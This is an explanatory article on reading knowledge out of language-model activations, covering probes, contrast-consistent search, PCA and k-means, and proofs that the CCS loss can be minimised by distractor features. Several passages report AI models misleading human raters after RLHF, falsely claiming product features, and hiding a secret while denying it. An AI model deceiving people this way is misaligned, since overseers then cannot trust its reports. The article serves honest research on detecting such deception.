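# Unsupervised discovery of knowledge in language model activations, and how distractor features such as banana versus shed defeat it

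## Activations, probes and the idea of reading out knowledge without labels

Unsupervised knowledge discovery is the attempt to find out what a language model takes to be true from its activations, the numbers it computes internally, without using labelled answers. Its best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested CCS and two related methods on film reviews that the methods could sort into positive and negative. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the methods often sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and their accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance.

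### Tokens, layers and activations

The language models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that predict what comes next in a text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the process with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. At each of a series of layers, the model recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector for "plays" can draw on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to give every possible next token a probability. "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, should get a high probability.

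The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, though some authors write "hidden state" or "embedding". Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of the prompt, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that token has received information from the whole text. For example, the model cannot compute whether "The earth is round" is true before it reaches "round".

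The choice of layer is less principled. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default but found that the middle layers worked better for two of their models. Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

### Features as directions

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is also a vector, and projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This gives a single number for how far the activation lies along that direction. A model represents a two-valued feature linearly if projecting activations onto some direction separates the two values, for example with French text at one end and English text at the other.

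The idea that networks represent features as directions goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". How far it extends is unsettled. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong claim that networks represent every feature they use as a direction from the weak claim that they represent some features this way. The strong claim has known counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is hard to refute, and the survey argues that a statement about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

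How well a probe works can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. The survey recounts an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to identify black and white stones from its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations already contained the information, but not in the terms people would naturally try first.

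Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple true and false statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and found that the larger LLaMA-2 models' activations for true and false statements separated along a linear direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose one way this could arise in a network that only predicts text, which they reproduced in a one-layer toy transformer. In their training data, true statements tended to appear next to other true statements, and false next to false, so telling the two apart helped to predict the text that followed. The toy network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

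### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input while the language model itself stays fixed. Most of the probes in this literature are linear:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the activation for the text x, θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can be treated as a probability. Training the probe means choosing θ and b.

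In supervised training, someone labels each statement true or false and an algorithm, usually logistic regression, adjusts θ and b until the probe's outputs match the labels. Marks and Tegmark found that a simpler method, subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, classified about as well and gave directions with more causal influence on the model's output. Research on unsupervised methods uses a supervised probe as a ceiling, to estimate roughly how much there is to find.

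A probe's high accuracy shows that activations carry something correlated with the labels, but not that this something is truth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier supervised probe (a small nonlinear neural network) and got 81–83% on scientific facts. On negated versions of such facts, the same kind of probe scored 37–41%, worse than guessing. Later work is more encouraging. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from early layers give inverted answers on negated statements, while those from middle layers handle them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether probes merely pick up wording. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes on statements about cities and their negations and tested them on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of LLaMA-2. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.50.

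In large enough models, supervised probes find something close to truth on clean factual statements. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes generalize well between most kinds of truth but fail on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, unless they are trained on all the kinds together.

### Why the model's own answer is not enough

Simply asking a model is unreliable because training rewards something other than truth. A model that learns to predict human writing also learns human mistakes. TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks used in *MechELK* (2026), has 817 questions in 38 categories that target falsehoods people tend to repeat.

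Most chat models then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this training when raters are short of time. They gave paid evaluators three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each computer program. After the training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

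*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that a result like that can occur without the model getting worse at telling right from wrong. The model in the study acted as a shopping assistant and sometimes had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. It claimed that the feature was present in 21% of such cases before training on human feedback, and in 85% afterwards. Its internal estimates, measured by the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, had not degraded to match, so the model had mostly stopped reporting what it represented.

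Safety researchers worry most about deliberate deception. Burns and colleagues suggest that agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other, might learn to lie undetectably while still representing internally that they are lying. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a mild version of this. One of their models gives replies that fit a female user but, when asked, denies knowing the user's sex. The most effective way to elicit the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This used no activations, so looking inside a model does not always work better.

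Ordinary models, which nobody has trained to hide anything, show a gap between what a probe can read from their activations and what their outputs express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It then compared how well the models' output probabilities and a supervised linear probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The probe did better by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

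A 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the general problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the report's central distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence in view. As long as the judge is right, the two give the same answers, so checking them against the judge cannot tell them apart.

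### What "knowledge" means here

Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a model's weights. Their criterion is that something in the weights produces consistently successful predictions. Gekhman and colleagues pair correct answers with plausible incorrect ones and define a model's knowledge of a fact more exactly, as the fraction of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Experiments on unsupervised methods use a simpler measure, in which researchers choose questions that the model can very probably answer and count how often the probe agrees with the reference answers.

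None of this settles whether models have beliefs. In 2021, Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word sequences without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply to both arguments that a model that only predicts the next token may still track truth, since tracking truth may be a good way to predict tokens. Whether a given model does so is then a question for experiment.

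In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for beliefs using behaviour alone. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains, including kidney disease screening, under 16 different prompts. They then asked whether a single number inferred for each case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. For the most capable models, this number ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time, but it did much worse for weaker models. They leave open whether being predictable in this way is all there is to having a belief.

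Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his advice. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes. Similarly, a probe can give accurate answers from a model's activations without reporting the model's own view. Its output counts as that view only if the model also uses the information that the probe extracts.

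### The trouble with labels, and the hope of doing without them

Supervised probes need labelled examples, but nobody can write labels for questions beyond human ability, where a probe would be most useful. Even on easy questions, labels are ambiguous. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe trained on sentences with uncontroversial labels might just as well learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" as "true", because these properties coincide on those sentences and differ only on sentences nobody could label.

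Labels also reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. If a labeller wrongly marks an obscure claim as false, but the model has learned that it is true, training penalises the probe for reading the model correctly. Farquhar and colleagues note that no well-defined procedure exists for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what its examiners think it knows.

One response is to train the probe only on labelled easy questions, in the hope that it will also work on hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, call this easy-to-hard generalisation and contrast it with unsupervised elicitation, which uses no labels.

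Without labels, a method needs another way to recognise truth. Burns and colleagues proposed using logical consistency. The answer to "Are cats mammals?" cannot be both yes and no, so whatever in the activations tracks truth should take opposite values for the two answers, and the same should hold across many questions. CCS searches for a direction with that property. It assumes that the model evaluates the truth of the text it reads, which Burns and colleagues concede is not guaranteed. It also assumes that few other features behave the same way, since otherwise the search could find one of them instead of truth. The banana and shed experiment concerns this second assumption.

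### PCA and k-means

Two older, general-purpose techniques are used alongside CCS, and neither uses logic. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For example, four prompts might have activations of only two numbers each: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). These are the corners of a wide rectangle centred on zero. Projected onto the horizontal axis, the points land at 3, 3, −3 and −3, with a variance of 9. Projected onto the vertical axis, they land at 1, −1, 1 and −1, with a variance of 1. Along an axis at angle α to the horizontal, the variance is 9cos²α + sin²α, which is never more than 9. The horizontal axis is therefore the first principal component, and cutting it at zero separates the two prompts on the right from the two on the left.

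If the right-hand points are the true statements, PCA has classified the statements perfectly without any labels. Suppose instead that left and right reflect an irrelevant word in the prompt, and that the small difference between up and down reflects truth. The calculation is the same, but each pair now holds one true and one false statement, so the accuracy on truth is 50%. The outcome depends on salience, meaning how much the activations vary along a feature's direction.

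The other technique, k-means, divides points into a chosen number of groups (two, for true and false) so that each point lies as close as possible to the average of its group. For the four points above, the best division again separates left from right.

Marks and Tegmark found both outcomes in real models. They built each dataset so that little besides truth varied, and in the larger models the top two principal components separated true statements from false ones. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface traits, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". When the activations came from the last word of a statement instead of the full stop after it, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so those ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

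## How the unsupervised methods work: contrast pairs, CCS, PCA and k-means

When a surface trait such as a statement's last word dominates the activations, grouping them will not show which statements are true. CCS and related methods try to avoid this problem by comparing each text with a near-copy that gives the opposite answer. The film review "I loved this movie." serves as an example of the steps.

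### The contrast pair

Burns and colleagues first turn the review into a question by asking whether its sentiment is positive or negative. They write the question out twice, once followed by the answer "positive" and once by "negative". These two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair. For this review x⁺ is true and x⁻ is false, but the method uses only the fact that exactly one of them is true.

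Any question with two mutually exclusive answers can be turned into a contrast pair. For general questions, the answer words are "Yes" and "No". For a news article with several possible topics, the researchers list the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one in random order as choice 1 and choice 2, then append the number of a choice. This uses the correct label to ensure that one of the choices is right, but training never uses information about which one.

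The language model then processes x⁺ and x⁻ separately, and the researchers record the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The last token normally belongs to the answer word, so its activation can reflect the review, the question and the proposed answer. The methods use only these pairs of vectors, not the answer the model itself would have given.

### Normalising each half

The two activations differ for two reasons. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and one text is true and the other false. Canavan and colleagues expect the answer word to account for most of the raw difference. Unless the answer word's effect is removed, it would be the easiest difference for an unsupervised method to find, but finding it would be useless because every pair contains both words.

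Normalisation removes it by subtracting an average from each half:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average of φ(x⁺) over all the reviews in the dataset, and μ⁻ is the average of φ(x⁻).

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 after "positive" and −5 after "negative", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The review "I loved this movie." then gives x⁺ = (5, 1) and x⁻ = (−5, −1), while "I hated this movie." gives x⁺ = (5, −1) and x⁻ = (−5, 1). The means over the two reviews are μ⁺ = (5, 0) and μ⁻ = (−5, 0). Subtracting μ⁺ from each x⁺ and μ⁻ from each x⁻ leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the first review, and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the second. This removes the effect of the answer word and keeps the difference between true and false.

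In real activations, subtracting an average removes only the part of the answer word's effect that is the same in every prompt, so any part that also depends on something else in the prompt can remain.

The result also depends on the mix of positive and negative reviews. If every review were positive, μ⁺ would be (5, 1) and μ⁻ (−5, −1), and subtracting these means would leave only zeros. With three positive reviews for every negative one, the second number becomes 0.5 and −0.5 for the positive reviews and −1.5 and 1.5 for the negative ones. The positive reviews are now closer to zero, where a little noise can push them to the wrong side of it.

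Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the labels in their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that CCS can fail on unbalanced data and argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised. The objection is fair, because balancing a set of questions requires some idea of the answers.

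Most implementations also rescale the activations. In the first version of their paper, Burns and colleagues divided each number by its standard deviation across the dataset. The current version uses a single factor based on the average length of the vectors. They report that CCS needs the subtraction to work at all, but that the choice of scaling matters much less. When a dataset has several wordings of the prompt, they normalise each wording separately.

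### The probe and its loss

CCS trains a linear probe on the normalised activations:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

The researchers interpret p(x) as the probability that the text x is true. With no labels to match, CCS learns θ and b by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the two probabilities in a pair do not look like the probabilities of a statement and its opposite. The loss has two terms:

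L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all contrast pairs. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

Suppose that the probe gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" a probability of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the probabilities add up to slightly more than one. The confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is 0.05. Other outputs compare as follows:

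| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The third and fourth rows show why the loss has two terms. A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency term alone by giving 0.5 to every text, and on the confidence term alone by giving 0 to every text. Together, the terms favour a probe that confidently picks one answer in each pair. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement must be either true or false.

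Removing the confidence term can also reduce accuracy much more than removing the consistency term. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term at a time and retrained the probes on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Without the consistency term, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% on film reviews and stayed between 94% and 100% on the other four datasets. Without the confidence term, accuracy was between 60% and 70% on all five.

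Schouten and Bloem tested whether the confidence term serves only to rule out the answer 0.5 for everything. They removed the term and ruled out that answer in another way, by fixing the length of θ at one, so that the probe could not shrink to zero, and discarding directions along which the training activations do not vary. Accuracy was still only 58–74%, which suggests that the term does more than rule out that answer.

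Their explanation is based on salience. The sigmoid gives values near 0 or 1 only when θ · φ̃(x) is far from zero, which for a θ of fixed length requires a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore favours such directions. Without it, the probe can settle on a direction where the activations hardly vary, so that both halves of every pair come out near 0.5 and trivially add up to one. On film reviews, Schouten and Bloem found that probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, which is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions. They warn that the term will favour high-variance directions even when the feature a researcher wants is less salient.

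Training starts from a random θ and adjusts it in small steps that lower the loss. Burns and colleagues make 1,000 passes over the data, repeat this from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss. The starting point can greatly affect accuracy. Schouten and Bloem used 30 starting points per dataset, reading activations at the answer word. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 88% on film reviews, but from 49% to 90% on SNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another.

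### From two probabilities to one answer

After training, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) are both estimates of the probability that the review is positive. They need not agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

The probe predicts "positive" if p̃ is above 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give p̃ = (0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.85, so the probe classifies "I loved this movie." as positive.

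A little algebra makes the rule simpler. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Because the sigmoid always increases and b is the same for both halves, this happens exactly when

θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

A trained linear CCS probe classifies a review by the difference between its two normalised activations, using only the direction of θ. The constant b affects training but not the final decision.

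### Which side means "true"

The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, although one gives "positive" 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 and the other reverses the numbers. Replacing θ with −θ and b with −b turns every probability p into 1 − p, so for every probe that gives high probabilities to true texts, there is another that gives equally high probabilities to false texts. The two probes have identical loss when the probabilities in each pair add up to one. Otherwise, the original confidence term slightly favours one probe for reasons unrelated to truth, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected. Training therefore sorts the reviews into two groups without identifying which group is positive.

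Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which group is true and which is false without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Spain" in the other, so one of them must be false. The combined statement "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must then be false too, so the group it falls into is the false one. This works only if the model also represents the truth of combined statements, and Burns and colleagues present it as possible in principle.

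In their evaluations they use a simpler method, calculating test accuracy under both readings and reporting the higher one. A probe that agrees with the reference answers 30% of the time therefore counts as 70% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call it truth-disambiguation. It uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it means that no probe can score below 50% and that random guesses average slightly more than 50%. Someone tossing a coin for each of 400 test questions would average about 52%. A probe with random, untrained parameters is therefore a better baseline than 50%, and Farquhar and colleagues include one.

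Later work also uses labels to choose the sign. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model outputs, trains CCS without labels and then uses the training labels to decide whether a high score means true or false. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports results for the better of the two signs and the best layer. Even with these favourable choices, CCS reached only 67% on school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, a set of chatbot replies.

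### PCA and k-means on the same pairs

Two simpler methods start from the same normalised activations and do without probabilities. For each review they take the contrast difference:

c = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)

Anything that adds the same amount to both halves of a pair cancels out in the difference. The film's name, the review's length and the reviewer's spelling are the same in x⁺ and x⁻, so much of their effect on the activations should cancel. In the two-number example, the difference is (0, 2) for "I loved this movie." and (0, −2) for "I hated this movie."

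PCA on contrast differences then takes three steps:

1. Calculate c for every review.
2. Find w, the first principal component of these differences.
3. Put a review in one group if w · c is above zero and in the other group if it is below.

Burns and colleagues call this method CRC-TPC, for contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component. Zero is the natural threshold because normalisation gives the differences a mean of zero. Like CCS, the method does not determine which group is positive.

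PCA on contrast differences works when truth is the main thing that varies from one difference to the next. Schouten and Bloem show how much this can depend on the token. At the answer word, the first component classified statements about cities with 99% accuracy. At the full stop after it, the first component had 51% accuracy, while the second component, which the method ignores, had 97%. The activations contained the information at both tokens, but at the full stop something else varied more.

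Burns and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about variance. A network could multiply its activations along some direction by ten and have the next layer divide them by ten again. Its behaviour would be the same, but PCA might pick a different direction. They therefore propose a variant, bimodal salience search, which looks for two compact groups regardless of how far apart they are. It minimises the variance inside the two groups divided by the variance overall:

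L(θ) = [var(θ · c below zero) + var(θ · c above zero)] / var(θ · c)

If four reviews project to −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, each group has a variance of 0.01 and the overall variance is 4.01, so the loss is about 0.005. If they project to −3, −1, 1 and 3, each group has a variance of 1 and the overall variance is 5, so the loss is 0.4. PCA would select the second direction because its overall variance is greater. Bimodal salience search would select the first because its loss is lower. Multiplying all the projections by ten changes neither loss.

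Farquhar and colleagues also applied k-means, with two groups, to the contrast differences. The algorithm begins with two randomly chosen centres and assigns each difference to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned differences and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The two final groups are the prediction, again without identifying which group is true and which is false. Unlike PCA, which looks for a single direction, k-means uses distances in the whole space, but a feature that produces large differences will dominate those distances too.

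### What Burns and colleagues found in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models, the largest with about 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. GPT-J predicts text from left to right, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa only encode text.

The ten datasets covered film and product reviews, news topics, logical inference between sentences, story endings, questions about a passage and everyday physical reasoning. The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each (500 for one smaller dataset), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They used about nine prompts per dataset, most taken or adapted from an existing collection, so that the results would depend less on any one wording.

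They compared CCS with the model's zero-shot predictions, the answers it gives when the prompt contains no worked examples. Models often favour one answer word, so the researchers also shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This calibration raised the average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They used logistic regression trained on the correct labels as a supervised ceiling.

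| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the calibrated answers by four points on average, but without T5 the advantage would be less than two points. CCS's accuracy also varied less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for the calibrated answers. PCA on contrast differences came close to CCS, with an accuracy of 70.1%.

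CCS could reach these scores by learning something specific to each dataset, so Burns and colleagues also trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others, including tasks with different answer words. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is good evidence that CCS finds something shared between tasks, but that could be, for example, how well an answer fits the question rather than whether it is true.

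The experiment closest to the paper's motivation used prompts designed to make the models answer wrongly. Each prompt began with a series of questions with absurd answers, such as that telescopes work by means of beams from the eye. Most models were little affected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same prompts rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

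The model gave worse answers while its encoder activations still seemed to hold the right ones, but the falsehoods in the prefix may not have been the cause. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the cause may have been the odd format. The result also depended on using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. With decoder activations, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as large a drop as in the model's own answers. The experiment shows that some activations are less easily disturbed than the output, which is a weaker result than detecting a lie.

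Another test better supports the claim that CCS does more than recover a model's output. It used product reviews and a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The answer word came before the review, so the model's predictions at the end of the text had little to do with sentiment. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, while a calibrated prediction from the model's outputs reached 71.6%.

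Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a representation of truth that is shared across tasks, and that CCS may approximately find it. They called the work a proof of concept that finding it might not require an external source of correct answers. They acknowledged that they had not tested models that actively deceive, and that CCS remained more than 12 points below the supervised ceiling. They did not add a rival feature to the prompts to test the assumption that few features besides truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation.

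## Why the consistency loss does not single out truth

The CCS loss is supposed to single out truth because few other features should take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss alone cannot do this, because any way of sorting questions into two groups, even by coin toss, can reach the lowest possible loss.

### Zero loss for any two-valued feature

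Let h be any rule that gives each question q the value 0 or 1. The rule could be whether the correct answer is "Yes", whether the question has an even number of letters, or whether a coin landed heads. Theorem 1 is about the probe that gives h(q) to one half of each contrast pair and the opposite value to the other half:

p(x⁺) = h(q)

p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

According to the theorem, this probe has a CCS loss of zero and predicts h(q) for every question. No probe can have a lower loss, because both terms of the loss are squares and cannot be negative.

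The proof consists of putting these two values into the formulas for the loss and the averaged prediction:

L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

p̃(q) = ½ [h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

The confidence term is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the braces is always 0.

The following table applies the theorem to four questions, with a coin toss as the rule h. Heads means 1, or "Yes".

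| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Tripoli in Libya? | Yes | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe gets two of the four answers right and has zero loss, the same as a probe that gets all four right. There are 16 ways to label four questions "Yes" or "No", and each has its own zero-loss probe. If a researcher scored all 16 probes and reported the accuracy of the better sign for each, the average would be 69%.

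The theorem holds because the loss compares only the two outputs within a pair. No term links one question to another, so reversing the probe's answer to any single question leaves the loss unchanged.

### Changing the predictions at equal loss

The probe in Theorem 1 outputs probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid approaches but never reaches. Theorem 2 covers ordinary probes, with outputs such as 0.2 and 0.7. Under this theorem, any probe can be turned into a probe for any other classifier without changing the loss.

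To prove this, Farquhar and colleagues first had to correct the confidence term. The original term, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², is small when one output is close to 0 but ignores outputs close to 1, which biases the probabilities downwards. Suppose a probe has to give the same probability k to every text. Its loss is then

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

This is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2, although nothing about the task makes 0.4 a better guess than 0.6. The symmetric version of the term also counts outputs close to 1 as confident:

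L_confidence (symmetric) = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

This version gives constant guesses of 0.4 and 0.6 the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues used it in all their experiments, and Schouten and Bloem later adopted it.

The construction behind Theorem 2 takes a probe p and an arbitrary classifier g and defines a new probe. On questions where p and g agree, the new probe has the same outputs as p. On questions where they disagree, it outputs 1 − p(x⁺) for x⁺ and 1 − p(x⁻) for x⁻. The new probe has the same loss as p and makes the same predictions as g.

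Suppose that for "Is Paris in Spain?" a good probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.7 to "No". Its averaged prediction is (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25, which means "No". If g labels this question "Yes", each output is subtracted from 1, giving 0.8 and 0.3, and the averaged prediction becomes (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, which means "Yes". The consistency term stays at 0.01. The symmetric confidence term is the square of the smallest of 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3. The change only reorders these numbers, so the term stays at 0.04. The original confidence term would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, so the theorem needs the symmetric one.

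The same steps work for any outputs a and b. The consistency term depends on the square of a + b − 1, and replacing a and b with 1 − a and 1 − b only reverses the sign of that number. The averaged prediction p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, on the other side of 0.5. The published proof does not handle the case where p̃ is exactly 0.5, which the replacement leaves unchanged. Exact ties are rare in practice, but the result does not apply to the probe that gives 0.5 to every text.

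A low loss by itself is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth. Burns and colleagues trained probes from several random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. This can filter out failed training runs, but it does not favor a probe for truth over an equally confident and consistent probe for something else.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems treat a probe as a table that can hold any two outputs for each question. A real CCS probe is much more restricted because it applies the same direction θ and constant b to every activation. Farquhar and colleagues say they have proved only that such probes exist. They have not proved that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

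If the activations have more dimensions than there are texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training questions except one that gives every question the same answer. It can't fit that one because normalisation makes the contrast differences average zero, so no direction can put them all on the same side. But a probe that fitted random labels this way would only have memorised them, and it would do no better than chance on new questions.

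The alternatives to truth that matter are therefore features the model itself represents, because a probe can recognise those in new texts. The probe's output must also change between the two halves of a pair, so the activations must combine the feature with the answer word in a form that normalisation does not remove.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reported signs of memorisation in real CCS probes. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss a probe would get by always outputting 0.4. For UnifiedQA on a dataset of everyday causes and effects, the probe often treated both answers to a new question as true, or both as false. It still classified well because it usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. So CCS could be accurate on new questions without giving consistent outputs.

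One of the researchers behind CCS replied below Roger's post that the difference between old and new questions matters little for an unsupervised method, because it can always be trained on the questions someone wants answered. That is a fair defence of judging CCS by its accuracy. But if a probe can reach a low loss by memorising, a low loss on the training questions is even weaker evidence of what the probe has found.

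### Low-loss probes in practice

Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that had very low loss and hardly any relation to truth. They used LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters, and contrast pairs made of short statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the statements without a negation were true. The probes had the following results at three of the model's 60 layers:

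| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output without negation | Average output with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation. At layer 52, they reached a low loss in some other way, again without learning truth.

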